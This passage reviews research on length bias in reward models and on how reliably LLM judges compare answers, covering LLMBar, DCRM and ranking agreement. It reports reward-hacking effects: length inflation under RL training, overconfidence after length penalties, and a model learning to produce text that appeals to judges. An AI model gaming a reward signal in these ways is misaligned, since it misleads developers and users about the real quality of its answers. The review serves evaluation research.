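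Three changes to the preference data had more varied effects. The first balanced the data so that, for every length difference, the longer answer won as often as it lost. The second removed the easy examples and trained only on those where the reward model had low confidence. The third added pairs in which the "rejected" answer was a good answer to a different question, so that the reward model had to use the prompt.

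| Reward model | WebGPT: accuracy, correlation with length | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Length-balanced data | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence examples only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model was barely better than chance, and the paper reports no successful PPO run with it. On RLCD, reward still correlated with length after balancing, and the trained model won only 44% of comparisons. Leaving out the easy examples hardly changed the correlation on WebGPT, which suggests they don't fully explain it.

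Training with the balanced Stack reward model produced a better language model than training with the standard one, even though the balanced reward model was eight points less accurate. The test pairs probably had the same length bias as the training pairs, so a reward model could gain accuracy by preferring longer answers. Accuracy on held-out preferences is therefore an unreliable way to choose a reward model.

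### Fresher labels and closer pairs

Even unbiased preference data goes out of date as training changes the model's answers. In *D2PO*, another paper Goyal co-wrote, Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) kept collecting labels during training. The language model writes two answers to a prompt, a reward model picks the better one, and DPO updates the language model using that preference. At intervals, a trusted labeller judges a small batch of new pairs, and these labels are used to update both models. The batch usually consists of pairs to which the reward model gave nearly equal scores, because labels for those pairs should be the most informative.

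Most of the tests used artificial tasks with a known correct score, so the researchers could check exactly how often a reward model was right. In one task, the language model had to fit as many of 30 given words as possible into a short text. Without updates, the reward model's accuracy generally fell during training, at some points to about 50%, which is no better than guessing, but it stayed useful when it was updated. On the word task, D2PO needed about 100 trusted labels to reach a score that took 300 when the language model learned from trusted labels alone. On arithmetic, it did not clearly reduce the number of labels needed.

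The results on realistic chat were weaker. With GPT-4 as the trusted labeller and 500 new labels, GPT-4 rated D2PO's answers above those of competing methods. But D2PO did not consistently improve scores on length-controlled AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge to compare answers and statistically corrects for their length. Fresh labels keep a reward model's preferences close to its labeller's, but they can't correct the labeller's preferences.

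Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, looked instead at which pairs to train on. Two answers can differ in correctness, but also in length, tone and formatting, and DPO learns from all of these differences at once. A useful pair should differ a lot in quality and little in anything else. Their measure, the distance-calibrated reward margin, is

DCRM = (σ(r) − 0.5) / (e + p + 1)

Here r is the difference between the two answers' reward model scores, and σ(r) is the Bradley-Terry probability for that difference. In the denominator, e is the number of token changes needed to turn one answer into the other, and p is the difference between their log-probabilities under the starting model. Suppose two pairs both have r = 0.04, which makes the numerator 0.01. If e + p + 1 is 125 for the first pair and 500 for the second, the first has four times the DCRM. Padding one answer increases e, so pairs that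 differ mainly in length have a lower DCRM.

Huang and Goyal compared several ways of building preference data from the same 60,000 prompts. The worst method paired an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model and always labelled the stronger model's answer as better. This lowered Llama-3.2-1B's win rate on length-controlled AlpacaEval from 14.2% to 10.3%. The stronger model's answers consistently differed in style, such as by using more emojis, and the trained model picked up that style. Taking both answers from the model being trained and labelling them with a reward model raised the win rate to 22.8%. Across many datasets, the average distance-calibrated reward margin (DCRM) had a correlation of 0.59 with improvement, compared with 0.43 for the reward difference alone.

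Huang and Goyal then used DCRM to choose pairs. The usual method samples several answers and pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. They instead considered every possible pair and took the one with the highest DCRM. The table gives win rates on length-controlled AlpacaEval.

| Source of the answers | Llama-2-7B: usual pairs → DCRM pairs | Llama-3.2-1B: usual pairs → DCRM pairs |
|---|---|---|
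| The model being trained | 22.4% → 22.4% | 22.8% → 24.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 15.5% → 17.4% | 19.4% → 21.7% |
| One answer each from Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B | 14.1% → 16.8% | 20.0% → 24.5% |

The last row shows the largest gains, but its comparison is the least fair because the usual method had only one answer from each model. The full formula may not be necessary. In one test, dropping e raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 22.4% to 24.0%, though it lowered results on two other benchmarks. DCRM also relies on a reward model for r, so any bias in those scores affects DCRM unless the denominator offsets it.

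### Length bias in newer models

*A Long Way to Go* used one family of small models, capped answers at 156 or 256 tokens, and relied on simulated judges. Both follow-up studies also used small models, and DCRM's judge was GPT-4o-mini. Newer work finds that length bias persists but has become less uniform.

Reward models trained in the ordinary way still tend to score longer answers higher. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) trained a standard reward model on a newer preference dataset and found a correlation of 0.53 between score and length. The best correction tested reduced it only to 0.47. Some developers now select their data to prevent this bias, but doing so can overcorrect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models school maths problems with a wrong answer, a concise correct answer,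 and a padded correct answer nearly three times as long. An older model scored the padded answers higher than the concise ones, while several of the newest scored them lower, sometimes ranking a long correct answer below a short wrong one.

People don't always prefer longer answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 votes by researchers on answers to scientific questions. After controlling for content and citations, they found that the researchers had no significant preference for longer answers, although two of the four LLM judges tested had a strong one. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) compared answers to clinical cases and found that the preferred answers were systematically longer but not safer. Its basic length comparison doesn't separate length from content, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

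Training against reward models can still make answers much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), a standard run with GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, doubled Qwen3-8B's average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified reward kept the average at 1,178 tokens and still raised the model's score on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard from 77.2 to 92.8, so much of the improvement didn't require longer answers. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that correcting for length and formatting lowered the win rates of models trained on open-ended prompts by only 2.4 to 2.9 points and didn't change their ranking. At least for those models, the effect is much smaller than the 2023 results would suggest.

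The training algorithm can also make answers longer, even without human preference data. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, cites a flaw in GRPO that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones, even when the reward depends only on correctness. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's guide, recommends changing how the algorithm averages over tokens in such cases and leaving the reward unchanged.

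Penalising length can also cause new problems. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model against a current reward model and subtracted points for every token. The average answer fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the penalty showed neither change. A likely reason is that expressions of doubt are easy to cut, since they take up space and reward models tend to mark them down. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same, so a developer who checked only that accuracy and answer length would have thought the fix had worked.

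Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published studies of ways to reduce bias, including *A Long Way to Go*. None reported enough to show that a method had removed one bias without strengthening another. They recommend training a model against each corrected reward model and checking its answers for changes in accuracy, confidence and flattery as well as length.

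## How well do language models judge other models' answers?

Most of the win rates in the previous section came from LLM judges. If these judges share the weaknesses of reward models, they can make a flawed training method look successful. To test a judge, researchers need pairs of answers in which one is clearly better, and ordinary preference data rarely provides them. In two widely used datasets, human annotators agreed with each other only 66% and 63% of the time, while random guessing would produce 50% agreement.

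*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which Goyal co-wrote, introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other doesn't. For 100 "natural" pairs, the researchers took examples from existing datasets, discarded those that were a matter of taste, and edited others until one answer was clearly better. They built the other 319 "adversarial" pairs so that the wrong answer often looks better than the right one.

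### Building a misleading pair

The largest adversarial group, with 134 pairs, uses "neighbour" instructions. One of the paper's examples starts with a request for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4.

1. The researchers searched the same dataset for the most similar instruction that was still different enough to need another answer. They found one asking how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general.
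2. A weak model, LLaMA-7B, answered the original instruction with "144".
3. For the rival answer, they took the dataset's existing answer to the neighbour instruction, which came from a stronger model. It explains the method in full sentences and gives the formula 6s².
4. Four judges based on ChatGPT compared the two answers in both orders, giving eight verdicts. The researchers dropped any pair that most of the verdicts got right, and this one survived.
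5. They then checked the pair by hand, noticed that 144 was wrong, and changed it to 96.

In the finished pair, one answer gives only the correct number, and the other is a well-written explanation that never gives it. In one of the other adversarial groups (92 pairs), GPT-4 wrote the neighbour instruction. In another (47 pairs), it wrote a plausible but unhelpful answer. The researchers devised the pairs in the last group (46 pairs) themselves.

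Two experts judged a sample of 80 pairs from LLMBar and agreed on 94% of them. Both were authors of the paper, but neither had built the pairs. LLMBar separated strong judges from weak ones, although the two groups had scored about the same on three older test sets.

### Prompts that helped GPT-4

With a plain prompt asking which answer was better, GPT-4 got 93.5% of the natural pairs right but only 73.1% of the adversarial ones. Zeng and colleagues tried several ways to improve this:

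- **Rules** tells the judge to put following the instruction first, and to mark down answers that contain more or less than the instruction asks for.
- **Metrics** has the judge first write up to three questions that a good answer to this instruction should satisfy.
- **Reference** has the judge answer the instruction itself, then use that answer for comparison.
- **Swap** has the judge compare the answers in both orders and, if the verdicts conflict, weigh its two explanations and decide.

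| GPT-4's prompt | Natural pairs | Adversarial pairs | Same verdict in both orders (adversarial) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.5% | 73.1% | 89.0% |
| Rules | 95.5% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Rules, with reasoning before the verdict | 94.5% | 76.6% | 87.6% |
| Rules and Swap | 94.5% | 80.1% | 96.0% |
| Rules and Metrics | 93.0% | 82.0% | 88.3% |
| Rules and Reference | 95.5% | 82.6% | 88.0% |
| Rules, Metrics and Reference | 96.0% | 82.8% | 88.2% |

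Swap made the verdicts more consistent but no more accurate. Rules alone accounts for nearly eight of the ten points gained on adversarial pairs, possibly because it gives the judge the standard that LLMBar applies. The human experts had also been asked which answer better followed the instruction, while the plain prompt asked only which was better. Their 95% agreement on adversarial pairs is therefore more fairly compared with the judge's score of about 81% to 83% with Rules than with its 73% under the plain prompt.

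Asking GPT-4 to reason before its verdict lowered its accuracy by four points. Zeng and colleagues read its explanations and found that GPT-4 often favoured the more polished answer even more strongly when it reasoned, so it tended to justify its initial mistake.

The researchers also tested two reward models, one trained on people's preferences and one on preferences produced by language models. The models scored 70% and 68% on natural pairs, but 38.0% and 31.1% on adversarial pairs, which is well below chance and so suggests a bias towards the wrong answer. A preference for longer answers is a likely cause, because the wrong answer in the adversarial pairs is usually the longer one.

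The researchers filtered LLMBar's pairs against ChatGPT, so ChatGPT's score of 32.0% with a plain prompt is unfairly low, and models with similar weaknesses may also be at a disadvantage. GPT-4 may have had an advantage on the pairs where it wrote the wrong answer. LLMBar covers only single instructions, not conversations, and doesn't measure qualities such as harmlessness.

### Newer judges on the same pairs

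Many smaller judges still do badly. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested 50 open-weight models on the adversarial pairs and found an average accuracy of 45.6%, even after averaging over both answer orders. On easy pairs, the median judge scored 89%. One weakness of LLMBar is that a judge could score about 80% on the adversarial pairs by always picking the shorter answer.

Mukherjee and Sitaram also trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, using human labels. It picked the right answer 84.6% of the time. After they removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, it was still right 68.6% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a control with shuffled labels. The judges' activations therefore contained useful information that their verdicts didn't reflect. The classifier gave no such advantage on JudgeBench, a test where length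 is a poor guide to which answer is correct.

Special training helps judges, but they can still score below an older model. In *VERA* (2026), it raised a 14-billion-parameter judge from 57.1% to 70.2% on the adversarial pairs, but GPT-4 had scored higher in 2023 with a plain prompt.

Most newer results come from RewardBench, whose Chat Hard category combines LLMBar's adversarial pairs with difficult pairs from MT-bench. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning before the verdict does help on these pairs. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that can answer directly or reason at length first. Reasoning raised its accuracy on Chat Hard from 60.1% to 78.8%, while a rubric raised it to 68.9% and a reference answer from a stronger model to 70.3%. Unlike the GPT-4 of 2023, Qwen3 was trained to reason at length, which probably explains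 the different result. The smallest version, with 0.6 billion parameters, stayed below 50% even with reasoning.

Reward models have improved even more. *ReasonGRM* (2025) lists two with scores of about 91% on Chat Hard, compared with 74.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge. Scores this high are hard to interpret because some labels are probably wrong. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the answers of 114 models to find items where stronger models were more likely to reject the official label. They flagged about 10% of Chat Hard, though the rate for its LLMBar items may differ. GPT-5.4 classified 81% of the flagged items across the benchmarks they studied as mislabelled or subjective. One leading reward model, Skywork-Reward V2, matched 78% of the flagged labels on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for its peers. It may have been trained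 on data that overlaps with the benchmarks or tuned too closely to them.

### Telling similar models apart

LLMBar tests a judge's individual verdicts. Developers more often use a judge to compare whole models, and justify this by showing that the judge's ranking matches Chatbot Arena's. *The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025), which Goyal also co-wrote, argues that this check is too easy. It includes models of very different ability, while a developer usually wants to know whether a new version is slightly better than the last.

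The study measures agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which considers every possible pair of models. If P pairs are in the same order in both rankings and Q are in opposite orders, then, ignoring ties,

τ = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Suppose a judge ranks six models, of which two are strong, two average and two weak. It puts the three groups in the right order but reverses the two models within each group, so it gets 12 of the 15 pairs right and three wrong. Its tau is (12 − 3) / 15 = 0.6, which looks respectable, but its tau on the three close pairs alone is −1.

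Xu and colleagues recalculated tau using only pairs of models with close scores on a benchmark. The table compares each benchmark's ranking with Chatbot Arena's.

| Benchmark | All pairs | Less than 10 points apart | Less than 5 | Less than 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, not length-controlled | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.21 |

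A tau of 0.87 means that the benchmark orders about 93% of pairs as people do, and 0.20 means about 60%. Recent papers report improvements of roughly two points on these benchmarks. According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization report only AlpacaEval results. Several of the gains in Huang and Goyal's study of DCRM are also about two points. These gains are more convincing together than separately because most are in the same direction.

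The judges may not be at fault. There are few close pairs, and when two models are nearly equal, the human ranking may be wrong too. The paper acknowledges that such comparisons can be inherently ambiguous, but it gives no margins of error for tau. It also defines closeness by the benchmark's scores, so it doesn't separate pairs that people also find close from pairs where people see a clear difference that the judge misses. In response to doubts about the Arena, Xu and colleagues say that most of their analysis uses votes from before June 2023, but their main AlpacaEval and WildBench comparisons use the May 2024 leaderboard.

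The paper's appendix shows that these figures can rest on very little data. On WildBench, another benchmark with an LLM judge, tau for pairs less than two points apart was 0.455, but the listed scores contain only 11 such pairs. WildBench ordered eight of them as people did, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in nine.

Some of the disagreement would remain even with a perfect judge. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the choice of prompts alone gives a win rate near 50% a standard error of about 1.8 points. The low taus are therefore weak evidence that judges can't recognise small improvements, but better evidence that a two-point gain on one benchmark means little, whatever the cause.

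### Choosing a reference model

Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval save money by comparing every model with one fixed reference model instead of with every other model. This works badly when the reference is much stronger or weaker than the models being ranked. If it beats two weak models on every prompt, both have a win rate of zero, and their scores don't show which is better. Two models that always beat the reference are also tied, at 100%.

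Xu and colleagues first tested this with 55,000 human votes released by Chatbot Arena. They ranked models only by their results against one reference model, trying ten references in turn. Agreement with the official ranking ranged from 0.40 to 0.58. It was lowest with the GPT-4 version that AlpacaEval uses as its reference. That model had more votes than any other reference, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the result. It was, however, the best reference for ranking other top models.

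The pattern was less clear with an LLM judge. The researchers reran AlpacaEval with 20 references from four levels of ability. Every level gave a tau of at least 0.70 over all pairs and less than 0.14 over pairs within two points. The weakest references produced the rankings closest to the human order within each group of test models, which the theory doesn't predict. Using several references didn't help AlpacaEval when the total number of comparisons stayed the same.

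*Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* found a clearer pattern when it tested 22 reference models with five judges on Arena-Hard. References of middling strength worked best, and the strongest and weakest worked worst. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, using Gemma 3 27B, a middling reference, produced a ranking that had a rank correlation (tau) of 0.96 with the ranking from comparing all models with each other. Using o3, the strongest reference, lowered the correlation to 0.82. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts didn't help rank the others.

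The study also calculated how many prompts a benchmark needs. If one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts that separate them, detecting this reliably takes 617 such prompts. With o3 as the reference, only 45% of prompts separate a typical pair, so the benchmark would need 1,372 in total, nearly twice as many as Arena-Hard has.

### Biases of current judges

Some well-known biases have almost disappeared. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (October 2026), Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff compared five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, with two older ones. They changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict and counted how many verdicts changed, beyond those that change when a judge sees the same prompt twice. Swapping the order of the answers changed 37 in 100 verdicts for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for any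 2026 judge. The newer judges also mostly ignored claims that a majority of people preferred one answer or that a famous model had written it.

Other biases have persisted or reversed. GPT-3.5 Turbo favored padded answers, while all five newer judges penalized padding enough to reject a better answer that had been padded. Some recent reward models also overcorrect for length. Penalizing padding may help the newer judges on LLMBar, where the right answer is usually the shorter one. Emotional tone and invented citations still swayed verdicts as much as before. These results are harder to interpret, because rewriting an answer in an angry or fearful tone may also make it less clear, and a judge may be right to distrust an invented citation.

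Judges may also favour their own answers, but some studies have probably overstated this. A judge that can't solve a problem may pick its own wrong answer because it misjudges that answer as correct, and it might pick the same answer from another model. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, allowed for this by checking how often judges chose other models' wrong answers. Only 51% of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

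The prompt's wording still matters for some models. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), a longer prompt reduced DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 99.6% to 82.3%, but reduced GPT-5.5's only from 100% to 98.0%.

### When judges agree with each other

Developers sometimes use several judges and treat agreement among them as a sign of accuracy. As with human votes, this is reasonable only if the judges make different mistakes. Lukassen and colleagues found that judges often make the same mistakes. Some changes of tone reversed almost every judge's verdict, while others affected almost none.

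Song, Zheng and Xu (2026), in *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, had Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 score 32 models on 100 writing tasks. The three judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers had a correlation of only 0.72. The models ranged from untuned ones to strong reasoning models, so the 0.99 mostly reflects easy comparisons, the same weakness that Xu and colleagues criticised.

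The judges also agreed partly because they used the same scoring rubric. When each judge wrote its own rubric, the correlation fell to about 0.24. Giving them the same five headings, such as content and style, restored much of the agreement, even though each still wrote its own criteria.

In one task, a model wrote an investor pitch for a Chinese tutoring company. Claude gave it 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 9.9, praising its professional presentation. Neither they nor the third judge, GPT-5.1, mentioned that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. Song and colleagues then had the judges write down relevant background knowledge before creating a rubric. Claude's score fell to 6.5 and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, while Gemini still gave 9.9.

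Across the two models tested this way, the procedure reduced agreement between judges. Song and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the original consensus was shallow. The tutoring example supports their interpretation, but separate rubrics would reduce agreement even if the added knowledge were useless. Without human scores for the same answers, lower agreement can't show that the new verdicts were more accurate.

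*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used a small reasoning judge to train Llama-3.1-8B, a modest model from 2024. On Arena-Hard's creative writing tasks, the trained model scored 90.8% after a correction for style, just behind o3 at 92.4% and ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%. It had probably learned to produce text that appeals to LLM judges, including one that played no part in its training, rather than become one of the best writers in the comparison.
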